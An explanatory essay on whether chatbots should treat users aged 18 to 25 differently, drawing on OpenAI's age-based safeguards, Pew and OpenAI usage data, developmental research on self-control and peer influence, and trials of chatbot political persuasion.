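# Should conversational AI behave differently for young adults?

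## Young adults, chatbots and the line at 18

Conversational AI is software that answers people in open-ended dialogue. It includes general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and companion characters that play a friend or partner. Most people call all of them chatbots. Companies and legislatures have begun to write rules for what chatbots say, decline, disclose or encourage, and many of these rules concern children. In the United States, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and ten of the bills contained provisions specific to minors, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS.

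Protections for minors usually end at 18, but some of the risks they address, such as heavy reliance on a chatbot for comfort, may continue well past that age. One question is therefore whether chatbots should meet a separate standard for users aged about 18 to 25, stricter than the one for older adults and looser than the one for children.

### The same message, a day apart

Suppose a user whose ChatGPT account is linked to her mother's writes, on the evening before her eighteenth birthday, that she has been thinking about hurting herself. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, automated systems can flag the message for a small team of trained reviewers, who look for signs of acute distress. Her mother may then receive a text or email about a serious self-harm concern, but cannot read the conversation.

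The next evening the daughter, now 18, sends the same words. Under the rules in OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the teen protections are now off by default, and the link to her mother and the alerts have ended. Another person will learn of the message only if she has already set up Trusted Contact, the option for adults that OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). To set it up, she must name another adult, who then has a week to accept.

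Much stays the same when a user turns 18. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give anyone instructions for suicide or self-harm, and the service shows local helplines to adults too. The daughter loses the alerts to her parents, but some seventeen-year-olds never had that protection because they hadn't linked their account to a parent's.

The change at 18 is less visible when a user writes about a risky habit. Suppose a student says he takes a friend's stimulant pills to get through exams and wants help hiding it from his parents. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), an addition to the company's written rules for its models, calls for extra care with users under 18 on dangerous substances and on requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Under these rules, the model should also offer safer alternatives and point the teenager towards trusted people offline. For adults,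 the company's one-page comparison, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, describes balancing safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy, while still avoiding behaviour that could contribute to harm. An eighteen-year-old might therefore get a franker answer and less steering. It is hard to say how much franker, because these documents describe OpenAI's intentions and do not measure the model's replies.

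OpenAI moves an account out of its teen settings when it identifies the holder as 18 or older, which may happen before or after their actual 18th birthday. It is still rolling out this automatic switch, and it warns the user about a week ahead. An adult who wants to keep some of the teen safeguards can turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, but this does not restore all of them.

### Who counts as a young adult

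Here, "young adult" means someone aged about 18 to 25. *Navigating the ethical future of conversational AI use by youth* (Fogarty and Song, 2025) uses 19 to 24 instead, and many surveys use 18 to 29.

The idea that these years are a distinct period of life comes mostly from the American psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who named it emerging adulthood in 2000. He argued that people in industrialised countries now study for longer and marry and have children later than earlier generations did, so they spend some years having outgrown the dependence of childhood but not yet taken on the lasting commitments of adult life. He later described this period by five features: people explore who they are in love and work, change homes and jobs often, focus on themselves, feel neither adolescent nor adult, and see many possible futures. These features concern young adults' circumstances and outlook, not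 how well they reason.

Critics reply that the theory fits well-off students in rich countries better than it fits anyone else. The British social scientist John Bynner made this case in 2005, using studies that follow people born in the same year through life. He found that young people with more education were postponing adult roles, but many with less education still went early into work, parenthood or unemployment. Arnett had already said that the period exists only in societies that allow such a delay, so the dispute is partly about how many people the theory fits. A chatbot standard written with an undergraduate in mind may poorly suit a twenty-year-old with a full-time job and a child.

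Even organisations that serve both teenagers and young adults tend to draw the line at 18. The Jed Foundation, an American charity, works to prevent suicide in both groups. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, it asks companies not to offer emotionally responsive chatbots to anyone under 18. For adults, it accepts chatbots that help users practise skills such as communication, but asks that they not simulate friendship, romance or therapy. It proposes no intermediate standard for young adults.

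### How much young adults use chatbots, and for what

The best recent US survey is Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which polled 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Its youngest age group is 18 to 29, which includes people somewhat older than the young adults considered here.

| Share of US adults who use chatbots (%) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
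| At all | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| To search for information | 54 | 53 | 37 | 20 |
| For work tasks (employed adults only) | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| For fun or entertainment | 33 | 36 | 20 | 7 |
| For medical advice | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 |
| For emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| For companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

These figures change most sharply at about age 50. Adults under 30 are similar to adults in their thirties and forties, who if anything are slightly more likely to use chatbots daily. The clearest difference between the two groups is in using chatbots for emotional support. Adults under 30 are also the most confident in using chatbots, with 31 per cent extremely or very confident, against 23 per cent of the next age group. They are also the most pessimistic about AI, with 48 per cent expecting it to affect society negatively over the next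 20 years and 14 per cent expecting a positive effect.

Young adults are much more prominent in OpenAI's own data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, covers messages on the company's consumer plans but leaves out users under 18. Users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in July 2025, when the total was about 2.6 billion a day, according to an interview with Deming in the Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* gives the share as 46 per cent.

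The two sets of figures can both be right. Pew asks people in one country whether they ever do something, while OpenAI counts messages worldwide, so one student who sends fifty a day counts as much as fifty people who send one each. Usage also differs by country. Mehta (2026) reported in TechCrunch, in *OpenAI says 18 to 24-year-olds account for nearly 50% of ChatGPT usage*, that users aged 18 to 24 sent nearly half of all ChatGPT messages in India, and users under 30 sent 80 per cent. OpenAI's age figures also depend on the ages users state, so they overcount younger people if younger people are more willing to state their age.

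The 46 per cent figure is also becoming outdated. Users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, but older users' share was growing, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). By August, the company reported in *From asking to doing* (2026) that the share from people over 35 had risen in almost every country over the year, by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. However, the consumer data tend to understate young adults' share because they exclude accounts provided by universities, many of whose users are young adults.

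In the working paper, practical guidance, information and writing together make up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, and self-expression is a small part. This is consistent with the finding that one in five young Americans have turned to a chatbot for emotional support, because a person can do that twice a year and send a thousand messages about coursework in between.

### Four meanings of "behave differently"

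People who want chatbots to treat young adults differently may have different changes in mind. The simplest is to block content, so that the chatbot declines to give certain information or play certain scenes. In the case of the student and his pills, it might refuse to discuss doses. Blocking is easy to write into a rule, but it also most obviously takes something away from adults, who may need the information to stay safe.

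A chatbot can give the same information whether or not it flatters, flirts, speaks as though it had feelings or presents itself as a friend. OpenAI's current rules for teenagers, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), exclude romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence and any suggestion that the chatbot is conscious. Similar rules for 20-year-olds would change only the chatbot's tone and how it relates to them, and they could still get the same information.

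A chatbot may also try to persuade users to adopt a political view, buy something or live a certain way, either because its operator asked it to or because of tendencies it picked up in training. A standard could forbid this or require the chatbot to say that it is arguing for one side. Some users also become exposed to advertising when they turn 18, because OpenAI may show advertisements to adults on its free tier and Go subscription but currently shows none to teenagers.

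The last meaning concerns whom the chatbot refers the user to and who else learns what the user wrote. Encouraging a nineteen-year-old to ring a friend or a helpline has little downside for her. Alerting her parents without her consent breaches the confidentiality adults ordinarily expect, and might lead her to stop mentioning the problem. Trusted Contact avoids this by leaving the choice with her, but it alerts no one if she has not planned for a crisis.

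Evidence for one of these changes provides little support for the others. A finding that young adults grow attached to companion characters would be relevant to a chatbot's tone, but would have almost no bearing on whether it should block information on drugs.

### General assistants and products aimed at young adults

Most young adults use conversational AI through products made for the general public. In the Pew Research Center survey, 61 per cent of Americans under 30 use ChatGPT and 7 per cent use Character.ai, a service built around companion characters. A company that runs a general assistant has to find out or guess which users are young adults before it can treat them differently. Otherwise it must apply any rule meant for them to all adults.

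Audience-targeted AI is a chatbot that a company designs for, markets to or configures for a particular group, such as a tutor that a university gives its first-year students. The company already knows roughly who its users are. It has also chosen the chatbot's voice and purpose to suit them, so the company is easier to hold responsible for how well the chatbot fits. The same underlying model can be both general-purpose and audience-targeted, as when a university configures a general assistant for its own students.

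The distinction is easy to confuse with the one between assistants and companions. JCOTS rejects that second distinction as a basis for policy, arguing that the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features such as flattery, whatever the product is called. The argument is persuasive about a product's purpose, since people do turn to general assistants for comfort, but it doesn't address the product's audience. Audience is a separate matter, since a study aid may serve only 19-year-olds while a companion app serves adults of all ages.

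### Larger effects and higher stakes

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. In a trial where a chatbot argues for a new tax, the persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between the people it argued with and a control group. If the effect is 12 points among young adults and 8 among older people, age is a moderator, and it changes the effect by 4 points. If the effect is 10 points in both groups, age is not a moderator, even if young adults liked the tax better from the start.

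It is hard to measure whether a chatbot persuades young adults more than older people. If half the people in a trial are young adults and opinions vary equally in both groups, the margin of error around the difference between the effects on the two groups is twice as wide as the margin around the overall effect. If young adults make up only an eighth of the sample, it is about three times as wide. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that a chatbot persuades people but too small to show whether it persuades young adults more. A finding of "no significant difference by age" is good evidence that the effects are equal only if the margin of error around the difference is narrow.

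There are two possible grounds for a standard specific to young adults. A chatbot may affect them more than it affects older adults, or the same effect may have worse or longer-lasting consequences for them. Bad advice about a loan, for example, may sway a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old equally but do more damage to the younger one if that person has no savings and is borrowing for the first time. Arnett's description of these years as unsettled gives some support to this second argument, but the criticism of Arnett limits it, because the stakes vary so much among people of the same age. A 50-year-old close to retirement may also have more to lose from a bad investment than a student. Anyone who argues from higher stakes has to name the particular loss and show that it harms young adults more.

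Heavy use alone doesn't justify a separate rule for young adults. If each conversation affects them no more than anyone else, and the consequences are no worse, a rule for all adults also protects young adults, and protects them most because they have the most conversations. The company also doesn't have to work out anyone's age. JCOTS leans this way. It found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, and its first principle for legislation is to reduce extreme harms for all users. A narrower rule becomes more attractive when the protection has drawbacks, such as blunter answers or lost privacy, that older adults would bear for little benefit.

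## How self-control and resistance to social pressure develop after 18

One argument for giving young adults their own standard is that they are still worse than older adults at controlling themselves and resisting social pressure. Psychologists have studied both abilities closely, partly because American courts have used their research to decide how to treat young offenders.

Psychologists distinguish between cold and hot cognition. Cold cognition is thinking done calmly and without time pressure, as when a 19-year-old compares two student loans on a quiet afternoon, holding the figures in mind while she works out what each will cost. Hot cognition is thinking and self-control under strong emotion, time pressure or the influence of other people. If her boyfriend leaves her that night and she wants to post his private messages online, whether she stops herself depends on hot cognition. Someone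 can be good at cold cognition but poor at hot cognition.

### When each ability levels off

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, compared calm reasoning with self-restraint in more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. To measure calm reasoning, they tested working memory, had participants repeat digits backwards, and counted how many words each person produced in a minute. Their measure of self-restraint, which they called psychosocial maturity, combined a questionnaire about resisting pressure from friends, a series of choices between money now and more money later, a gambling game with some losing decks of cards, and a puzzle in which they timed how long people thought before their first move.

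Icenogle and colleagues found that reasoning in calm conditions improved steeply until about age 16 and changed little afterwards. Psychosocial maturity rose more slowly, and across the whole sample it was still rising at 30. But the pattern varied considerably between countries. Maturity scores levelled off during the twenties in the United States, while in Colombia they peaked in the mid-twenties and then fell. In Jordan and Kenya they had no significant relationship with age. In the other seven countries they rose at a steady rate, so the results there do not point to a particular age at which lawmakers should end a protection.

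Age explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity. By a rough calculation from that figure, the average 25-year-old scores about a third of a standard deviation above the average 18-year-old. A randomly chosen 18-year-old would therefore score higher than a randomly chosen 25-year-old about four times in ten.

The evidence on self-control in calm conditions is much firmer. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Executive function is the set of abilities people use to pursue a goal, such as planning, holding information in mind and suppressing an automatic response. In one of the 17 tasks, people had to look away from a light when it appeared. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15, then more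 slowly, and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. On average, more than 95 per cent of the improvement in accuracy, and nearly all of the improvement in speed, came before 18.

Studies of this kind can miss later changes if they treat all adults as one group. *Differences in the Efficiency of Cognitive Control across Young Adulthood* points out that many use everyone from 18 to 40 as the adult comparison group, which averages out any differences between 20-year-olds and 30-year-olds. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues avoided this by fitting a continuous curve. However, 85 per cent of their participants came from a Philadelphia sample that stopped at 22, so the curve beyond that age is based on far fewer people. They also used only emotionally neutral tasks, so their result does not show what happens when someone is frightened or angry.

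### Self-control under threat

*When Is an Adolescent an Adult?* (Cohen, Breiner, Steinberg and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment most directly relevant to this question, which tested 110 people aged 13 to 25 in New York and Los Angeles. In a go/no-go task, participants pressed a button for one kind of image and held back for another. Pressing when they should have held back counted as a failure of self-control. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deficit or Development?*, earlier work by co-author B. J. Casey had found that 13- to 17-year-olds made more impulsive errors when the images were emotional faces than when they were neutral. Children and adults did not show this pattern.

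The 2016 experiment added longer-lasting emotional states by having participants expect an unpleasant noise at some times and a money prize at others. Under negative emotion, whether brief or prolonged, people aged 18 to 21 performed worse than those over 21. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that self-control in some situations continues to develop after 18.

The study is also small. Its 110 participants were spread over 13 years of age, so only a few dozen can have been aged 18 to 21, and comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only large differences. The contrast between the calm and emotional conditions was also not entirely clear-cut. *The Role of Affective Control in Emotion Regulation During Adolescence*, which reproduces the results, describes performance in the calm condition as improving steadily with age, whereas Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found a plateau by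 20. The journal that published the study later issued a corrigendum, so exact figures are best taken from the corrected version.

### Resisting other people

People's own accounts suggest that they learn to resist pressure from friends mainly before 18. In *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence*, Steinberg and Monahan (2007) pooled four American samples totalling 3,676 people aged 10 to 30. Two of the samples were made up of people who had been arrested. Participants read ten pairs of descriptions and chose the one in each pair that fitted them better. In one pair, the choice was between people who go along with their friends to keep them happy and people who refuse even though it will upset their friends. On a scale from 1 to 4, average resistance rose from 2.91 at age 14 to 3.23 at 18, but was only 3.32 among those aged 23 and over.

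Steinberg and Monahan found no significant difference in resistance to social pressure between any two ages from 18 to 30. The margin of error around that last rise of 0.09 is about as large as the rise, so resistance may still grow slightly. They also followed the serious young offenders in their sample for three years and found little growth after age 20.

In an experiment that Steinberg and Monahan cite, Margo Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had people do a risk-taking task either alone or with peers. Peers' presence doubled risky behaviour among adolescents in their mid-teens and raised it by half among undergraduates, but made no difference among older adults. So students who describe themselves as independent on a questionnaire may still take more risks when they are with peers.

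Other experiments have tested whether people revise an answer after learning what others said. *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* (Ahmed, Foulkes and colleagues, 2020) describes one from 2018 by Lucy Foulkes and colleagues, in which participants rated how likely they were to do something kind, such as giving up a seat on a bus. They then saw an average rating, supposedly from earlier participants, and rated the same act again. All three groups aged 8 to 18 moved towards the average. Young adults aged 19 to 25, like those aged 26 to 59, did not change their ratings significantly.

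Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test on 520 people aged 11 to 18 and added unkind acts, such as making fun of a classmate. Influence in both directions declined steadily with age. These experiments measure what people say they would do, and people can easily change their ratings without changing how they act.

### How one person's choices change another's

In *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* (Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021), 784 participants aged 14 to 24 chose repeatedly between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and their choices could earn them real money. The researchers used these choices to estimate how quickly a reward lost value for each person as the wait grew longer. They used the formula V = R / (1 + kD), where R is the later reward, D is the delay and V is what the reward is worth to the person today.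 k measures impatience, and a higher k means that the reward loses value faster.

Suppose a participant can have £10 today or £15 in 30 days, and her discount rate, k, is 0.03. The later reward is worth 15 / (1 + 0.03 × 30), or about £7.90, to her, so she takes the £10. She then predicts a partner's choices and learns from feedback that he is more patient, with a k of 0.01. The £15 is worth about £11.50 to him, so he would wait. When she makes her own choices again, her k has fallen to 0.015, so the £15 is worth about £10.30 to her and she waits.

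The researchers measured the shift as the change in the logarithm of k, so halving k counts as the same shift whether a person starts out patient or impatient. In this example, she has moved by about 0.69 in natural logarithms, out of a gap of about 1.10 between her and her partner. One choice is not enough to measure the shift, so each participant made 60 choices with different sums and delays before meeting the partner and more afterwards. The partner was in fact a computer simulation.

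Older participants shifted only slightly less than younger ones. The correlation between age and the size of the shift was −0.10, so age accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation. The 569 people who came back about a year and a half later also shifted less than they had the first time.

To explain the decline, Reiter and colleagues looked at how sure people were of their own preferences. Someone who takes £10 today in one round and waits in a nearly identical round may not know how much she minds waiting. The researchers called this "preference uncertainty" and estimated it from how much a person's choices varied. In their model, a person's view of her own patience is a range of possible values, and the wider the range, the more she learns from someone else.

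In a simplified version of the model, the share of the gap to her partner that she closes is u² / (u² + s²), where u is her uncertainty about her own preference and s is how much she expects people's preferences to differ. She moves halfway to her partner if u and s are equal, and a fifth of the way if u is half of s.

Preference uncertainty fell with age, and once the researchers accounted for it, age no longer had a significant effect on the shift. They could not establish which caused which, since people who stop copying others may become surer of themselves as a result. The model also fitted younger participants less well, so some of their apparent uncertainty may have been a different way of making decisions. Over the follow-up period, uncertainty fell most steeply among participants who were 17 or younger at the start.

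Copying others was not necessarily harmful. Among participants under 18, those who shifted more towards their partner's choices later reported greater improvement in their friendships, and the researchers found no link between shifting and drinking, smoking or cannabis use. Participants of all ages also shifted more when their partner was more patient than they were than when their partner was less patient.

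A later experiment suggests that openness to influence does not keep falling throughout adult life. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2024), in *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence than young adults*, gave a similar task to 76 people aged 18 to 36 (average age 23) and 78 people aged 60 to 80. Each participant learned the preferences of one person more patient than themselves and one more impulsive. The older group's preferences shifted further towards the impulsive person's than the younger group's did, a small to moderate difference (r = 0.22). On average, the younger adults did not shift towards the impulsive person. The two groups responded about equally to the patient person.

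Su and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study that followed people in daily life. Those over 30 were better than younger adults at resisting a temptation when others around them were giving in to it. Openness to influence therefore seems to depend on what the influence is and whether other people are physically present. Choices about money are also weak evidence of how stable someone's political attitudes are, or of how students come to believe that heavy drinking is normal.

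### Does the brain mature at 25?

The popular belief that the brain finishes developing at 25 is hard to trace to any one study. It probably grew out of brain-scanning research in the late 1990s and 2000s, which found that parts of the brain kept changing after puberty. Jay Giedd and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health published one of the best-known of these studies in 1999, using repeated scans of people from early childhood to their early twenties. A study that stops at that age can show that the brain is still changing, but not when the change ends.

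Later studies included older participants. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes a study of 103 people aged 5 to 32, which found continuing changes in the fibres connecting distant parts of the brain. The article concludes that brain development does not end in adolescence. This supports the general idea behind the popular claim, but not the specific age of 25.

Some of these scans show the thickness or volume of brain tissue. Others track how water moves through it, which researchers use to infer where the nerve fibres run. A third kind gives an indirect measure of myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up nerve signals. None of them measures judgement, so researchers also have to test behaviour to find out whether a change in any of these features of the brain makes someone more sensible.

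Reiter and colleagues scanned the brains of 186 of their participants. People with more of a myelin marker in one region at the front of the brain became surer of their preferences over the next year and a half. But the amount was unrelated to how sure they were at the time of the scan, so nobody could have used it to identify the more mature participants.

Different measurements also give different ages. Mousley and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, studied how the brain's network of connections is organised from birth to old age. They found that the direction of change shifted at about ages 9, 32, 66 and 83, so 18 and 25 fall in the same phase. *A genomic lifespan program that reorganises the young adult brain* examined 269 samples of tissue from the front of the brain and found that changes in the direction of gene activity clustered around age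 26 in males and 27.5 in females. In *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers*, an indirect measure of myelin became stable only at about 37.

A turning point at 32 marks a change in the trend of a set of network measurements, not the age at which people become competent. The measurements are also imperfect. *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan* notes that long-range connections are uncertain in maps of nerve fibres drawn from scans. Someone could use this research to make an age limit of 26, 32 or 37 look scientific, but it doesn't show how well people of those ages handle a loan or a quarrel.

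### Alone with a chatbot

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and the findings on peers apply least directly to one. In Gardner and Steinberg's experiment, undergraduates took more risks when other young people were with them. People usually talk to a chatbot alone, so that result is no reason to expect a 20-year-old using one to be more reckless than a 40-year-old. A private conversation may even give the 20-year-old a chance to reconsider something her friends are urging her to do.

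However, people who copy others because they are unsure of themselves can do so without an audience. Reiter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which young adults shifted their preferences about as much towards those of a humanlike computer agent as towards those of a human partner. They did not shift when they saw equivalent choices that were not presented as anyone's preferences. A chatbot that seems to have tastes might therefore influence an undecided user who asks which of two jobs to take.

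Age seems to matter little here. The correlation in Reiter's study was small even across ages 14 to 24, and uncertainty fell most among those under 18. A 45-year-old choosing a care home for a parent may be just as unsure as a 20-year-old choosing a first flat. If uncertainty is what makes people easy to sway, a chatbot should take care with undecided users of any age.

The findings on emotion apply better to chatbots, because expecting a loud noise can weaken self-control even when no friends are present. A young adult may also turn to a chatbot when she is frightened, humiliated or furious. However, Cohen and colleagues found a difference only up to age 21, and they measured quick button presses. Typing a message takes longer, and a chatbot's reply could give the user time to calm down or make her angrier.

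Icenogle and colleagues suggest that the law set an age limit of 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and of 18 or later for decisions where those conditions may impair judgement. These limits would be difficult to apply to a chatbot, because the same student may ask for help with an essay and, ten minutes later, with a cruel message to her former boyfriend. To act on this evidence, a company would have to respond to signs of distress in what she writes, and it would have little reason to stop when she turned 26.

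## Whether young adults are easier to persuade

An argument can change someone's mind when she is calm, alone and in full control of herself. Political psychologists have mostly studied whether this happens more readily at 20 than at 50 by asking the same people about politics several times over a few years. Trials of persuasion by chatbots are much newer, and few compare age groups.

### How openness to change might vary with age

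Researchers have proposed three main accounts of how readily people's attitudes change at different ages. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood and are much more stable afterwards. According to the increasing persistence hypothesis, young people are also the most open to change, but openness declines gradually throughout life. The third account describes a U-shaped pattern in which people are open to change in early adulthood, resist it in middle age and become more open again in old age.

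Each account would suggest a different rule for chatbots. If openness drops sharply at about 25, a separate standard for young adults would cover the people who most need it. If it declines gradually, a 28-year-old is only slightly harder to sway than a 24-year-old, and any upper age limit is arbitrary. If it falls after young adulthood and rises again in old age, older people have as good a claim to protection as young adults.

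### Telling a change of mind from a careless answer

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she supports government health insurance, and two years later says she opposes it. She may have changed her mind, but she may also have misunderstood the question, or never had much of an opinion and picked an answer at random. If young people answer surveys more carelessly than older people, their attitudes will look less stable than they are.

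Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989) addressed this problem using American election panels, which are repeated surveys of the same people, from 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980. With three interviews, a researcher can separate careless answers from real changes in attitude. Carelessness weakens the match between any two interviews by about the same amount, however far apart they are. Real changes add up over time, so the first and third interviews match less well than neighbouring ones.

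In a simple version of the method, ρ is the reliability of the answers, meaning the share of the variation in them that reflects real differences in attitude. The stability s is the correlation between people's real attitudes at one interview and at the next. The correlations between the answers are then

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂, r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃ and r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃,

where the small numbers say which two interviews are involved. It follows that ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ and s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃. The table applies these formulas to two invented groups.

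| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second answers | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between second and third answers | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between first and third answers | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Reliability of the answers | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Stability of the real attitudes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Group B gave less consistent answers, but its members changed their minds no more than those in group A.

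Krosnick and Alwin found that underlying political attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults and that stability did not keep rising with age after that. This supported the impressionable years hypothesis and counted against the increasing persistence hypothesis. People aged 66 to 83 also gave less consistent answers, but this was because their answers contained more random error.

The simple method's weakness is that it assumes a person's next attitude depends only on their current one. If people lose trust in Congress after a scandal and regain it by the third interview, their first and third answers will match about as well as answers from neighbouring interviews, and the formula will treat the temporary loss as error.

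### Evidence from later studies

Krosnick later reached a different conclusion about old age. In 1998, he and Penny Visser reported that attitudes changed more easily in both early and late adulthood than in middle age. Middle-aged people considered their attitudes more important, felt more certain of them and believed they knew more about the subject, which may explain why their attitudes changed less. The two also found that people tend to believe, wrongly, that openness to persuasion declines steadily over a lifetime. That belief may make a separate rule for young adults seem better justified than it is.

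Tom Tyler and Regina Schuller argued in 1991 that people stay open to change throughout their lives. They found that personal dealings with public authorities changed older people's views of those authorities as readily as younger people's. On this account, older people's attitudes are stable partly because little happens to them that would change their minds.

In a 2013 study, the political scientist Elias Dinas examined the effects of Watergate, the scandal that led President Nixon to resign in 1974, using a panel that had followed American high-school students and their parents since 1965. The scandal changed the former students' party loyalties more than their parents'. Because both generations lived through the same event, this is better evidence for the impressionable years hypothesis than a comparison of stability. The former students were then in their mid-to-late twenties, though,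 so the study is not evidence that openness ends at 25.

Newer panel studies test whether a change in someone's views lasts. Suppose a man's trust in parliament falls from 6 to 4 out of 10 after a scandal. He may stay near 4 until something else moves him if he is still forming his view, but he will probably drift back towards 6 if his view has settled. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (La Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer, 2025) compared these two patterns in the Netherlands between 2018 and 2022, using one panel of secondary-school students aged 12 and over and another of adults. The students' trust in politics was still changing in lasting ways, while adults tended to return to their own usual level.

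This supports the idea of impressionable years but suggests that, for trust, much of the settling happens before adulthood. The study compared schoolchildren with adults in general, so it gives no separate results for people aged 18 to 25. Other research that la Roi and colleagues describe is mixed. Political trust among Belgian students aged 16 and 18 had changed little two years later, which suggests that it had settled early. But in a long-running American survey, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey found that lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger adults. Later events such as divorce or the birth of a child can also shift attitudes for years, though usually not by much.

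### Why unstable opinions don't show that a message works better

A young adult may change her opinions more often because she has more experiences that could change them. In a few years she may leave home, start a job, vote for the first time and meet people unlike anyone she grew up with.

In another invented example, she hears 40 new arguments about a tax in a year and her father hears 10. Each argument moves the listener's opinion one point in a random direction. By the end of the year, she will typically be about 6.3 points from where she started and he will be about 3.2, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of arguments. Her opinion looks twice as unstable as his, even though each argument affected them equally.

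People with weakly held opinions aren't necessarily easier to persuade. Someone who has never thought about pensions may accept the first good argument she hears, or she may not be interested enough to read it. Even if a chatbot persuades her in the morning, her flatmate may change her mind that evening. To find out whether a message works better on young adults, researchers have to give the same message to people of different ages and compare each age group with its own control group.

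### What chatbot trials say about age

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials so far, all British, in which chatbots argued with 76,977 adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the chatbots shifted opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. About 40 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later. Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which suggests that people were responding to what looked like evidence.

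These trials contain some indirect evidence about age. The researchers trained some chatbots on data that included participants' age, gender and politics, so the chatbots could learn which replies work on which people. Personalisation of all kinds added only 0.43 points on average. If young adults were open to some special kind of argument, giving chatbots their age should have made a bigger difference. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that messages aimed at particular groups persuaded people little more than one generic message did. However, the small gain from personalisation doesn't rule out that the same general argument moves younger people further.

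The clearest sign that age matters comes from the Polish part of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The study had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the United States, the groups that talked to pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots ended up 2.9 points apart. In Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points when the chatbots could argue normally, and much smaller when they were told to avoid facts and evidence. All these gaps are between groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so the effect compared with a control group would be smaller.

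Lin and colleagues then used a causal forest to look for traits that predicted how much the chatbots affected people in Canada and Poland. A causal forest builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people into groups, such as those above and below 40, to find where the chatbot's effect differs. Traits rank higher when the trees split on them more often and earlier. In Poland, age ranked first among 18 traits, and the chatbots had smaller effects on older people. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first, ahead of age, and the chatbots had larger effects on people who trusted AI more.

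The Polish result is a reason to take age seriously, but it is weak evidence on its own. Lin and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and a different trait ranked first in the second country. A high rank also does not mean a large difference. Algorithms of this kind tend to rank traits higher when they have many possible values, as age does, because there are more places to split the data. Nor does a downward slope from 18 to old age show that 22-year-olds differ from 32-year-olds.

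Polish politics may also explain part of the result. In the first round of that election, most voters under 30 backed neither of the two candidates in the experiment, according to exit polls. Younger participants may have been easier to persuade because they were less committed to either candidate, and they might have been much harder to persuade on a subject they cared about.

### Why AI's lead over humans is a different measure

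*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers tested whether 14 participant characteristics changed the size of AI's lead, and only two did. The lead was larger among people who had agreed less with the chatbot's position beforehand and among those who knew less about the issue.

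If age was one of the 14, it did not significantly change AI's lead over human persuaders. But this would not show that AI persuades all ages equally. Suppose that AI moves young adults by 18 points and human persuaders move them by 12, while AI moves older adults by 12 points and human persuaders move them by 6. AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, so age does not change it, even though AI has a much larger effect on young adults.

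The same caution applies to the researchers' donation experiment, in which AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. The researchers adjusted for age, which accounts for older people giving more or less in general but does not test whether AI influenced them differently.

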